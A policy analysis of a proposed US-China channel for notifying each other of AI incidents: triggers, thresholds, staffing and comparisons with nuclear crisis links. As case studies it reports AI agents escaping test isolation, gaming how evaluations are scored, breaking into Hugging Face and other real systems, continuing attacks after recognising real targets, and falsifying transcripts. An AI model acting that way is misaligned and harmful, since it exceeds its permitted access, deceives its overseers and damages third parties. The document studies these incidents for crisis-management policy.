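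Xiao adds the condition that both governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. The presidents met in Shenzhen despite the new chip controls, so Beijing did not treat this condition as absolute, at least at the presidential level. Xiao also wants researchers to be able to meet without fearing trouble over future travel. She criticises her own side as well, saying that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda, which left Washington to shape much of the discussion.

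Chinese experts differ about where to begin. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), Sun Chenghao proposes first extending the agreement on human control of nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers, and perhaps to other strategic weapons. He advises against rushing into substantive military talks. Qi, by contrast, would have the two countries explore a contact mechanism for accidents with military AI. Sun's approach might delay a mechanism for handling incidents such as one involving a drone in the South China Sea.

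### Two wish lists

In June 2026, China Daily printed another list of shared risks, covering automated cyberattacks, deepfakes, fraud, and biological and chemical dangers. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) attributes the list to Fred Teng, head of the America China Public Affairs Institute, who also wanted emergency channels for attacks on critical systems. All the experts in the article, including Teng, work in the United States, so the list should not be read as a Chinese position. The newspaper's decision to print Teng's ideas suggests that they are acceptable in Beijing, but it does not amount to an endorsement.

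Brookings' *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* is a better American comparison. It proposes common standards, limited sharing of information about misuse, and an emergency hotline. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the limits on the American side.

| Subject | American proposals | Chinese proposals | Extent of agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency contact | Formal and informal channels (Brookings) | Contact points first, a fuller mechanism later (Xiao) | Close; Xiao would start smaller |
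| Who caused an incident | Use the line to clarify it (Brookings), or leave it out (Elmgren and Koh) | Send an estimate, but no verdict (Qi) | Unsettled, even among Americans |
| Testing models | Common standards (Brookings) | Compatible formats, without one-sided standards or audits of weights (Cai) | On exchanging methods only |
| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Share prompts, outputs and suspected types of actor (Brookings) | Cooperate against them; make labels on AI-generated content compatible (Xiao) | On the aim, less on the data |
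| Export controls | Keep them out of the talks (MacCarthy and Schonander) | No new restrictions just before talks (Xiao) | None on the controls themselves |
| Open-source models | Keep policy on them out of the talks (MacCarthy and Schonander) | Don't restrict them in the name of security (Cai) | Neither seeks a deal to restrict them |

The two sides are closest on emergency contact, and what they agree on there would be easy to carry out. On other issues, they sometimes agree more on wording than on policy. Brookings wants common standards so that criminals can't choose whichever country's models have the weakest restrictions. But openly released models are especially hard to restrict, since users can run and alter their own copies. Cai could support "common standards" in a joint statement and still oppose restrictions on these models, the rule that would matter most to the Americans.

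"Misuse" is similarly ambiguous. Xiao's English article describes preventing misuse by non-state actors as the most promising area for cooperation. The corresponding sentence in the Chinese translation on the CISS website, which CISS offers for reference only, refers to preventing the misuse of AI technology and does not mention non-state actors. A translator may have shortened it. In a negotiated text, though, the shorter phrase could also cover misuse by governments, and American and Chinese officials would then have agreed to different things.

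Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity expert on the Chinese team, said at the 2025 Brookings event that governments had spent years discussing responsible behaviour in cyberspace but couldn't verify it, so they ended up accusing each other of breaking the norms. He hopes AI talks will do better by concentrating on technical safety.

Technical terms can also imply an accusation. Xiao wants the two countries to notify each other of AI vulnerabilities, and in the same article she recounts that a Chinese national database listed a flaw in Anthropic's Claude as a "backdoor". Alibaba then banned the model internally. A backdoor is usually a hidden way in that someone left on purpose. If Beijing had used that word in the AI incident channel, American officials would have had to decide whether China was reporting a fault or accusing an American company of planting one.

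## Which events would justify a call

An American official who hears that an AI system has misbehaved has to decide whether to tell Beijing, and the only criterion in the September texts is the word "incident". Bessent's New York proposal for a notification system, also reported in The Tribune's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, sets a national security threshold. That is not much easier to apply, because a break-in at almost any large company could affect national security, and investigators may need weeks to find out whether it did. The details were apparently still open on 3 October, a week after the summit, when *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) described the system as something Washington was going to propose.

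Three experts who spoke to VOA in October offered narrower ideas. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, as in his hospital example. Melanie Sisson, who studies security and technology at Brookings, distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI.

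These ideas would lead to very different numbers of calls. An agent that reads a few files on a Chinese company's server and then leaves would meet Triolo's description but fall far short of Chan's. Sisson set no minimum size for either of her categories, though she said an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders.

### Four candidate triggers

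The proposals can be reduced to four triggers, though none of the proposers uses exactly this wording:

- Serious harm: an AI system has killed or injured people in the other country, stopped an essential service there or caused economic damage on a similar scale, or will probably do so within hours.
- Apparent attack: an AI system has done something that the other government has noticed, or probably will notice, and could reasonably take for a hostile act by the caller's government.
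- Loss of control: an AI system run from the caller's country is acting outside what its operators authorised, they cannot promptly stop it, and it is capable of causing serious harm.
- Third-party danger: the caller learns that someone in a third country, or a criminal or terrorist group anywhere, has an AI system that is causing serious harm in the other country or could soon do so.

The serious-harm trigger follows Chan and is close to Elmgren and Koh's definition of an incident. Its weakness is that the government receiving the call often already knows about the harm. If a hospital in Chengdu loses its computers, Chinese officials will hear about it from the hospital. They need Washington to tell them the cause and how to stop it.

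The apparent-attack trigger comes from Ruhl's example of a stray drone and Tom's Hardware's description of the September discussions. It requires no damage, so a harmless drone flying straight at a destroyer would qualify. But the caller has to guess how the event looks to the other side. Triolo's trigger partly fits here, because an intrusion by an AI agent may look like espionage even if the agent damages nothing. Australia, for instance, has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

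Loss of control is closest to Sisson's category of research accidents. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued before the September talks that officials needed a serious conversation about this risk in particular. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that a May 2026 policy from Chinese regulators names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and requires developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour.

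The words "run from the caller's country" are there because the operator and the developer may be in different countries. In August, researchers said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had escaped a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute (also reported by The Standard). The British operators would know about such an event long before anyone in Beijing.

The third-party trigger covers Ruhl's foreign laboratory and the non-state actors on Bessent's list. It would also cover one of Elmgren and Koh's examples, in which non-state actors steal a frontier model's weights and copies spread across the world's networks. A government could warn others about this before anyone had used a stolen copy.

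### What people knew about the Hugging Face attack, and when

Two events from July 2026 are useful for testing these triggers because the companies involved have published dates. The better known is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them without the safeguards of its public products, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, though nobody at OpenAI had intended the break-in.

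Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. The attack seems to have grown mainly out of the agents' attempts to learn how the test was scored so that they could pass anyway.

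A foreign government watching its own servers could hardly have guessed this motive. The victim didn't guess it either, and nor, for a week, did OpenAI:

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack and says it has told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
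| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI points to unusual behaviour, with no visible link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) correctly identified the attacker as an autonomous agent system, but the company did not know which model the system used. It thought this might be a commercial model with its restrictions removed, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. On that day, nobody outside OpenAI could have told the attack apart from a crime.

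OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes earlier signs. In late May, an internal team at the company saw an agent using an improvised message board, and also saw some unauthorised internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realise what the message board meant. No government had heard of any of this, so a trigger for calls between governments could not have caught it.

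### Anthropic's discovery

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into real systems in six of those runs, affecting three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, they did have access, and they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. In four of the six runs, a model carried on after recognising that its target was real. The most serious case exposed credentials and a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems.

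Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records, and notified the organisations on the 27th. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That distinction matters little for a crisis line, because the intrusion looks the same to the organisation either way.

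People who define incidents differently would disagree about whether to report these. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classes them as an incident because the unauthorised access actually happened, though the monitor's entries do not represent the OECD's official views. They probably wouldn't count under Elmgren and Koh's definition, since nobody needed an urgent, large-scale response. Both definitions are sensible, but if Washington used one and Beijing the other, each would think the other was either hiding things or wasting its time.

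### Five cases

The other three cases are hypothetical. The first is the American swarm in the South China Sea. The second is Ruhl's third-country laboratory, whose advanced system has started behaving dangerously. In the third, a criminal gang outside both countries uses a Chinese open-weight model to shut down hospitals in the United States. Bessent has worried publicly about such models, telling Axios that the Chinese "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*.

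| Case | Serious harm | Apparent attack | Loss of control | Third-party danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | No | Only if the victim had been Chinese | Yes, though OpenAI noticed only on 19 July | No |
| Anthropic's three breaches | No | Only if a victim was Chinese | Over by the time Anthropic knew | No |
| Stray swarm | Only if it is about to hit something | Yes | Yes, if it can do serious damage | No |
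| Third-country laboratory | Not yet | Possibly | No, because the operators are elsewhere | Yes |
| Criminals with an open-weight model | Yes | Yes, if investigators suspect Beijing | No, because the model does what the gang wants | Yes |

No single trigger covers all five. The Hugging Face attack, as it happened, qualifies only as a loss of control, and only on some readings of the definition. For eleven days after the agents reached the internet, OpenAI did not know that it needed to stop them. But it stopped the tests soon after it looked into the alert of 19 July, so a lawyer could argue that it had always been able to stop its agents promptly. If negotiators want to include systems that operate unnoticed, they will have to define loss of control to include cases where a developer doesn't notice that it needs to stop a system.

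With that change, Anthropic's breaches, which went back to April, would also have counted as losses of control. But by the time anyone could report them, Anthropic had stopped the tests. A notice to Beijing might still have been useful, but it would not have been urgent.

On 20 July it was reasonable to fear that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had reached other systems too, which gave Washington a reason to call Beijing. OpenAI later found that they had used accounts on four other online services during the attack. But the known victim was not Chinese, and a detailed report would have revealed to a competitor what an unreleased American model could do. A call would also have gained at most about a day, because OpenAI published the main facts the next day.

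The swarm shows why it is dangerous to wait for harm. Under the serious-harm trigger alone, an American officer might not call until a collision was close. The best time to tell the PLA that the drone has malfunctioned is while it is still a strange object in the distance, because a captain whose ship has just been damaged is less likely to listen.

In the case of the third-country laboratory, Beijing would have to consider how it had learned about the system. If the laboratory's own government had announced the problem, Washington would probably have heard as well. If Chinese intelligence had found out by spying on the laboratory, the call would reveal the spying, possibly in a country allied to the United States. Ruhl doesn't discuss this problem. Chinese officials could avoid part of it by describing only what the system was doing, for example that traffic from certain addresses was probing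 power companies, without saying who had built it. American officials could check such a message themselves, but they might need the laboratory's name to get the system switched off.

The criminal case reverses the usual direction of the call, because American officials would see the damage first and Beijing might know nothing about it. The most useful message would be a question from Washington, perhaps asking whether the Chinese developer knew how to recognise its model's activity on a network. A list of triggers that covered only governments with something to admit would omit this case.

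### The price of a badly placed threshold

If the threshold is too low, the staff at the other end receive so many notices that they miss the important ones. If it is too high, the important notices never arrive. A rough calculation shows how the two errors compare:

serious events handled in time = serious events × share reported × chance that the receiver acts in time

A government could report every incident and still leave its counterpart worse informed than if it had reported fewer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are four serious events a year. Under Triolo's trigger, governments might report all four, along with two thousand small intrusions by AI agents. If the tired staff act in time on half of the serious notices, they handle two events. If a higher threshold cuts the total to twenty notices, including three of the serious events, and the staff act in time on 95% of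 the serious ones, they handle an average of 2.85. If the threshold is so high that governments report only one serious event, the staff handle an average of 0.95 at the same rate. With more staff or better software, the low threshold could work best.

Bessent's national security threshold carries the opposite risk. The official in Washington can't send anything until he has decided that an event crosses the threshold, and agencies may argue about that for days. If governments use the channel only for national emergencies, even a message about something smaller will alarm Beijing, so an officer with a puzzling but probably minor problem might keep quiet.

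One solution is to set one threshold for urgent calls and a lower one for routine notices. Chan's own remarks lend some support to this. In a passage from the spring that MacCarthy and Schonander quote, he favoured "sharing limited information about AI misuse or safety incidents" and mentioned no minimum level of harm. Elmgren and Koh's regular non-emergency exchanges would suit such information. Anthropic's breaches could have gone to Beijing in a weekly bundle of notices for staff to read during working hours.

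Marking notices as urgent only works if governments don't do it for every notice. They could count how often each side uses the label and discuss the numbers at the standing dialogue, much as hospitals review false alarms. A government that had sent fifty urgent notices about trivial intrusions would have to explain them there.

### A right or a duty to call

Under Elmgren and Koh's voluntary scheme, a trigger permits a government to call, whereas the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents imposed a duty to do so. The choice between permission and duty affects how many calls each side receives and what it can conclude from silence.

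If calling is optional, silence means very little. But if Washington has promised to report every malfunctioning drone and has always done so, a PLA officer who sees a drone behaving oddly and has received no message has some reason to think it isn't malfunctioning. That inference is dangerous if Washington hasn't noticed the malfunction. If the Hugging Face agents had attacked a Chinese platform under such a rule, a week of American silence would have looked like evidence of intent, even though nobody in the American government is known to have had anything to report.

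A duty can therefore begin only when officials learn of an event, and both sides would need to agree that silence before then proves nothing. This leaves a loophole, since a government could avoid the duty by not asking its companies too many questions. (Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government.)

A duty to call makes most sense for apparent attacks. The other government can see the event for itself, so it has a fair chance of finding out later if the government responsible for calling knew and said nothing. It also has the most to gain from a prompt explanation. If the two governments promised to report every loss of control, including those that stayed inside a company's own computers, neither could tell whether the other was keeping its word. Both would probably break the promise, and each would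 suspect the other of doing so.

The two governments would probably agree only to allow calls about dangers from third parties, not to require them. Intelligence agencies will not agree to a rule that could force them to reveal how they learned about a foreign laboratory. They might agree to pass on a warning when they judged the danger serious enough to risk revealing this.

### Calling before the facts are known

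Imagine again that the platform attacked in July was Chinese. It discovers the intrusion on 16 July, and an official in Beijing asks Washington whether the agents are American. The American official calls the main AI companies. OpenAI, which at that point thinks it is at most another victim, honestly tells him that it knows of no connection. If he passes this on as "they aren't ours", he will have told Beijing something false, and he will have to admit it four days later.

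He would do better to say that he doesn't know yet, that his government ordered no attack as far as he can establish, and that he will call again the next morning. This will disappoint someone whose servers are under attack, but he won't have to retract it later.

The way the two American companies found the connection suggests that governments should call before they finish investigating. On 20 July OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and contacted the platform. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in its own response to the attack, and that one of OpenAI's server names had appeared in its investigation. Each company held part of the evidence, and they established the cause by comparing what they had. Two governments could do the same, though a Chinese platform might be reluctant to give its security records to an American company.

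Even careful first accounts need correcting. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that a "pre-release" model had taken part, and a week later it explained that this was a research prototype it had never intended to release. OpenAI also said at first that the models had been trying to obtain test solutions, but METR concluded in August that curiosity about the scoring system drove the attack more than a wish to steal answers. An account can change in this way without anyone having been dishonest, but a suspicious government could easily treat each correction as an exposed lie.

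The investigators' evidence was also imperfect. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. It had so much material that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools, which it describes as often unreliable. If outside experts with unusually good access still had doubts six weeks after the attack, an official can't be expected to know everything on the first night.

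The first message should therefore keep to what someone has observed, such as when the event began, which systems are affected and whether it is still going on. Guesses about the cause can follow, with the confidence levels that Qi recommends, and each message should give the time of the next one. The two governments could also agree in advance that a correction is not an admission of bad faith, although this might be harder to honour in a crisis than to sign.

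This is also a reason not to base triggers on cause. Sisson's distinction between accidents and deliberate attacks helps in deciding how to respond to an incident, but on 16 July Hugging Face could not have told which it was facing. A duty officer needs a trigger he can apply to what he can observe at the time.

### The shortest list that covers the cases

Two triggers are enough for the five cases. Serious harm doesn't need a separate trigger, because a routine notice is enough for harm that has ended and that nobody could mistake for an attack. Loss of control and third-party danger can share one trigger, since the government in danger cares more about whether the system is still active than about who was supposed to control it.

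The swarm would justify a call as an apparent attack, and the third-country laboratory would justify one as an uncontained danger. The gang's attack on American hospitals would also count as an uncontained danger, and as an apparent attack if Beijing learned that Americans suspected China. The Hugging Face agents would have required a call if they had attacked a Chinese platform. As it was, Washington could have chosen to call on 20 July, while OpenAI was still finding out where its agents had been. Anthropic's breaches would go into the routine notices unless one of the three organisations was Chinese.

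The list might read:

1. A government must call as soon as its officials learn that an AI system has done something, or is about to do something, that the other government could take for an attack by the caller's side.
2. A government may call when an AI system that nobody has contained could cause serious harm in the other country, whoever built it or runs it.

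## Who would answer the line

A trigger is only useful if someone is there to apply it. Suppose the American AI agent has just disabled the hospital in Chengdu, and a notice from Washington appears on a screen in Beijing at 03:20. Somebody has to read it and pass it on, somebody has to judge whether it is true, and somebody has to decide how China will respond. A very well-informed minister could do all three alone, but is unlikely to be awake at that hour.

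### Three jobs

The duty officer receives messages, translates them, sends a receipt and forwards them to the right people. She needs standing permission to wake senior officials. In Beijing she also needs good English, an up-to-date phone list and enough technical vocabulary to avoid translating "agent" in an American message as "spy". If the notices contain only technical facts, she doesn't need a very high security clearance.

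The technical analyst judges the message. In the Chengdu case, he would ask the hospital whether the internet addresses in the notice match the traffic in its own records, and whether blocking them stops the agent. He has to understand AI agents and network security. He also needs a higher clearance than the duty officer, because his country's intelligence services may have information that contradicts the notice. He needs little formal power as long as hospitals and telecoms companies take his calls. Triolo told VOA that a channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, whom the governments could place in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.

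The third person is an official who can give orders to other agencies and speak for the government. He doesn't have to know how a model works, but on the American side he needs unusual access to secrets. To tell Beijing that nobody in Washington ordered the attack, he has to ask the agencies that run secret cyber operations, and they have to answer truthfully. A diplomat who had never heard of an operation could deny it in good faith and be wrong. So a disclaimer requires a more senior person than a warning does, and will probably take longer.

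### How the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center works

Since April 1988, the State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center and its sister center in Moscow have exchanged the notices that arms control treaties require. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes how the American center's staff keep watch around the clock, translate incoming messages immediately and send them to the agencies concerned. Every two hours, a person at one end contacts a person at the other to test the line.

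The center sent and received about 5,000 notifications in 2022, or roughly fourteen a day, based on its own figures, which Gottemoeller and Zhukov reproduce. About 2,070 of these were made under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, which expired in February 2026. Without them, the total would have been about 2,900.

The State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012) lists diplomats, civil servants and technical support staff among the center's staff, but gives no head count. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one position around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and five or six to cover illness and leave. A desk that always had both a watch officer and a separate translator would need about twice as many.

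Most messages follow formats that the governments negotiated in advance. Gottemoeller and Zhukov call these notifications "in essence preauthorized", because an officer can send one without asking superiors for approval each time. For anything the formats don't cover, the staff can send an ad hoc message. They did so on 11 September 2001, when American forces had gone on high alert and the Pentagon's military link was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, had the center tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". Putin was the first foreign leader to call President Bush after the attacks, and he offered help. He may not have needed the reassurance, but sending it took very little effort.

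In 1995 Norwegian scientists told the Russian Foreign Ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket, but for reasons still unknown the notice never reached the Defence Ministry. When Russia's early warning staff saw the unexpected rocket, President Yeltsin put his strategic forces on high alert. For several minutes he and his commanders considered whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear launch.

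Gottemoeller and Zhukov assume that the Russian center would have delivered the notice, which is plausible because the center is inside the Defence Ministry. They concede that there is little public evidence of the centers preventing an escalation, and Gottemoeller isn't a neutral judge, since she was the chief American negotiator of New START. Still, the 1995 case shows that a warning can reach the right country on time and be useless because nobody forwards it.

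The center already handles some related subjects, which by December 2024 included international cyber incidents (Gamberini, 2024, *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*). But the State Department's web page *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*, archived in December 2020, does not list Chinese among the center's six working languages or China among its partners.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8086* (2026), which two members introduced in March, would fix the language problem by requiring the center to have a linguist on duty at all times who can translate Mandarin and Russian. It would also give the center a basis in law. The linguist would have to know technical arms control matters, but the bill does not mention AI. In November the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) still listed the bill among legislative proposals.

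### Candidates in Washington

Neither government has said which office will answer the line. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had also agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of those either.

The Treasury leads the talks, and Bessent can reach the president, so he could do the third job. His department is also involved in domestic AI security as a partner in Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that Trump created by executive order in June 2026. According to CDO Magazine, Gold Eagle brings AI developers, infrastructure operators and federal agencies together to find and repair software flaws. That experience is useful, but it differs from staffing a desk overnight to receive messages from a foreign government.

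Beijing may also wonder what else the Treasury does with the information. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent kept chip controls out of his September proposal. Two months later, the Treasury and the State Department both helped draft the new restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Choosing State instead would therefore not remove this suspicion.

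The State Department does have the watch officers, the forms and the experience. Elmgren and Koh add that its new Bureau of Emerging Threats is expected to deal with AI models that have advanced cyber capabilities. The Risk Reduction Center is in the part of the department that handles arms control and international security. DiNanno (2026), who runs that part, told senators in March that a reorganisation in July 2025 had raised the number of bureaus under him from three to five. An AI desk would have to compete with those bureaus' other work for his attention.

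CAISI has people who can judge a technical message, which State lacks. It has agreements with the major American laboratories to test models before release, and the administration's AI Action Plan directs it to set standards for responding to AI incidents. Elmgren and Koh suggest giving an AI center a director from State and a deputy from CAISI. They borrow this pattern from the Risk Reduction Center, which has a State official as director and a senior military officer, traditionally from the Air Force, as deputy.

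CAISI is awkwardly placed to answer the line, however, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which writes the chip controls. Chinese officials already have a reason to keep quiet about rented chips, and they would be even more cautious if their reports went to colleagues of the people who draft the restrictions. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing not to use incident reports to enforce export controls, though Beijing would have no way to check that the agreement was kept.

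The White House's AI task force, which Trump announced on 4 October and calls the Super Intelligence Force, has the right people for the third job. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include Vice President Vance, Bessent and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. If Beijing asked whether an American agency was behind an attack, this group could probably find out faster than anyone else in Washington.

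But the task force is temporary. It has 120 days to report, until about 1 February 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. The White House can extend the task force's work or hand its functions to an agency. Under its charter, the task force must review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, so it could reasonably recommend a permanent host for the line. When members met the AI companies on 3 December, the White House statement covered auditors and internal controls but not a line to Beijing (CNA, 2026). Clayton's other post is also a problem, because Chinese officials would hesitate to tell the head of American intelligence about a weakness in one of their systems.

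The Pentagon would have to be involved whichever office hosts the line. Only its officers can say whether a stray drone is malfunctioning, and it runs some of the cyber operations that a disclaimer would have to rule out. Yet Bessent, who has no authority over those officers, announced the leaders' understanding on military AI instead of Hegseth. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", a phrase that Pentagon officers would have to apply.

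Given these responsibilities, it would make sense for State to monitor the line, CAISI to keep analysts on call, and the White House to name an official and a deputy who can get answers from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Bessent could continue negotiating without also having to answer the line.

### Candidates in Beijing

China's Foreign Ministry is the natural partner for the US State Department. Sun Xiaobo heads its arms control department, coordinates its AI affairs, and co-chaired an AI dialogue with Britain. But Elmgren and Koh point out that the ministry lacks technical expertise. It would have to forward nearly everything, and forwarding is the step that failed in Moscow in 1995.

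The Cyberspace Administration has the expertise, since it issues China's AI regulations and oversees security assessments of models before release. It is also close to the senior leadership, and Elmgren and Koh think it could send notices to technical staff without first passing them up the political chain. They consider it as a supporting agency or even as the lead host. One complication is that it is both a Communist Party organ and a state body, and they recommend that it take part as the state body.

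The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises China's telecoms companies, so it could help block an agent's traffic across the country. That power is useful once someone has understood the notice, but it doesn't make the ministry especially suited to receive it. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of research institutions that acts as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its experts could judge a message well, but they have no power to order a hospital or a telecoms company to do anything.

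The PLA would need to see notices about military systems and about any cyberattack its forces might respond to. It could also host the Chinese end of the line. The American and Russian nuclear centers have worked together for decades, although one belongs to a foreign ministry and the other to a defense ministry. The mismatched delegations at Geneva caused trouble because they had to hold a conversation, but the staff at two desks would only need to use the same forms. The objection to having the PLA host the line is that Beijing tends to cut military contacts first when relations are bad.

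Reliance on supervision from above would hamper all five bodies, and reorganisation can't fix it. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the Chinese government as "not at all accustomed" to routine communications without constant supervision from above. A duty officer who needs approval to send even a receipt will be slow to reply at night, even if her English is excellent. China does exchange missile launch notices with Russia, so it can run such a routine when it wants to. It reportedly gave Washington little warning of a submarine missile test on 6 July 2026, which may have reflected policy more than habit.

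### One call from alert to decision

Here is how the Chengdu call might go if every role were filled. The times are invented and follow Beijing's clock.

| Time | What happens | If nobody fills the role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 03:05 | The company phones the American duty officer, who opens a form and calls an analyst | The company phones whichever official it knows, who may never have heard of the form |
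| 03:10 | The American analyst asks which addresses the agent is using and whether it is still active | The duty officer can report only that a company is worried |
| 03:20 | The duty officer sends the facts. Her counterpart in Beijing sends a receipt and calls an analyst | The notice waits until the office opens in the morning |
| 03:50 | The Chinese analyst confirms with the hospital that the addresses match, and the hospital blocks them | Beijing has an American claim that it can't check, and the agent is still inside |
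| 04:15 | An American official, having asked the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, approves a second message saying that no agency ordered this | Beijing knows what happened but not whether Washington intended it |
| 04:30 | A senior Chinese official reads both messages and the analyst's finding, decides to hold back any retaliation, and asks for an update at 06:00 | Officers lower down prepare for an attack because nobody has told them otherwise |

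The hospital gets help 45 minutes after the company's call, before any senior official in either capital has made a decision. This is possible only because the first message follows an approved format and the Chinese analyst is allowed to contact the hospital directly. If the American duty officer had to find a deputy secretary to sign the notice, the wait would delay every later step.

The denial takes much longer, and it should, because if Washington sent it with the facts at 03:20, the official would be guessing about his own government's operations.

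The call could also go wrong even if everyone is at their desks. Suppose the agent has taken over accounts on another company's servers, so the addresses in the notice don't match the hospital's records. The Chinese analyst might conclude that Washington was hiding the real source. He needs a way to ask the American analyst about the discrepancy, either through the two duty officers or on a direct line between the analysts. If the channel carried only notices, he would have to take his doubts to the senior official at 04:30.

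### Drills and proof of origin

The test every two hours shows that the line works and that someone is awake, but not that an analyst will pick up at four in the morning or that the senior official's deputy has the right number. Gottemoeller and Zhukov propose crisis communication exercises and suggest measuring how quickly routine messages are translated and passed to the agencies. For the AI incident channel, the two governments could agree on the week of a drill but leave the hour open, mark each message clearly as an exercise, and time how long it takes to reach the person who would decide. Each side could then fix its own delays without telling the other what had caused them.

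The State Department already has some practice at reaching its leaders quickly. The Foreign Service Journal (2003) recounts that staff at the department's Operations Center, a separate crisis desk, immediately alerted Secretary of State Colin Powell's party in Lima on 11 September 2001. But those officers were reporting an attack that anyone could recognise. A notice about a misbehaving AI agent is harder to explain to someone who has just woken up, and a drill would let the staff test which explanations work.

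Beijing also has to know that a message came from Washington. A forger could send a false alarm, or a false admission that an American agency had attacked a hospital. Software can now imitate an official's voice well enough that an ordinary phone call proves little. Digital signatures are the usual remedy for text. Each government keeps a secret key and gives the other a matching public key, preferably in person. The sender's computer uses the secret key to produce a code that depends on every character of the message. The receiver checks the code with the public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the message.

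A digital signature proves where a message came from but not that it is true, and an intruder who gains access to the computer that holds the key can sign false messages. This is a serious possibility for a line meant to report AI agents that break into networks. At the Risk Reduction Center, communications specialists operate the secure satellite and private network links, and watch officers handle the messages. An AI desk would need similar separation and a second channel for confirming anything alarming.

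### When the people change

A channel that depends on Bessent knowing He Lifeng could stop working if either man left his post, even if neither government decided to close it. At the start of their meeting in Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would be no problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", but Trump has about two years left in office. Less senior officials can leave sooner. In November, Trump replaced the White House's cyber director after a series of technology outages.

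The nuclear centers have kept operating through much worse than a change of personnel. Their staff continued exchanging notices after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. When Russia suspended New START in February 2023, the United States voluntarily kept sending notifications under the treaty until June, and the two sides still tested the link several times a day. The watch officers had standing instructions, so leaders did not have to decide each day to keep talking.

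But treaties gave those officers something to send, and the AI incident channel isn't based on a treaty. A new administration that lost interest could move five or six watch officers to other work without having to withdraw from anything, and Beijing might find out only when a message went unanswered. A test every two hours would at least reveal the change the same day.

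## A separate AI line or an addition to military and cyber links

The United States and China already have several crisis links. As Ruhl suggested in 2024, they could agree to discuss AI incidents on one of these instead of setting up a new line. That would save time and money, provided the existing links work and are suited to AI incidents.

### The links Washington and Beijing already have

| Link | Since | Who talks | Subject | Condition in 2026 |
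| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders' line | 1998 | The two presidents | Anything urgent | Unclear |
| Defense Telephone Link | 2008, with video from 2015 | Defence ministers and senior officers | Military crises, notices of major military activities | Restored on paper, with little known use |
| Theatre-command contacts | Video call in 2024, meeting in 2026 | The American commander in the Pacific and Chinese regional commanders | Mainly encounters at sea and in the air | Active, but by appointment |
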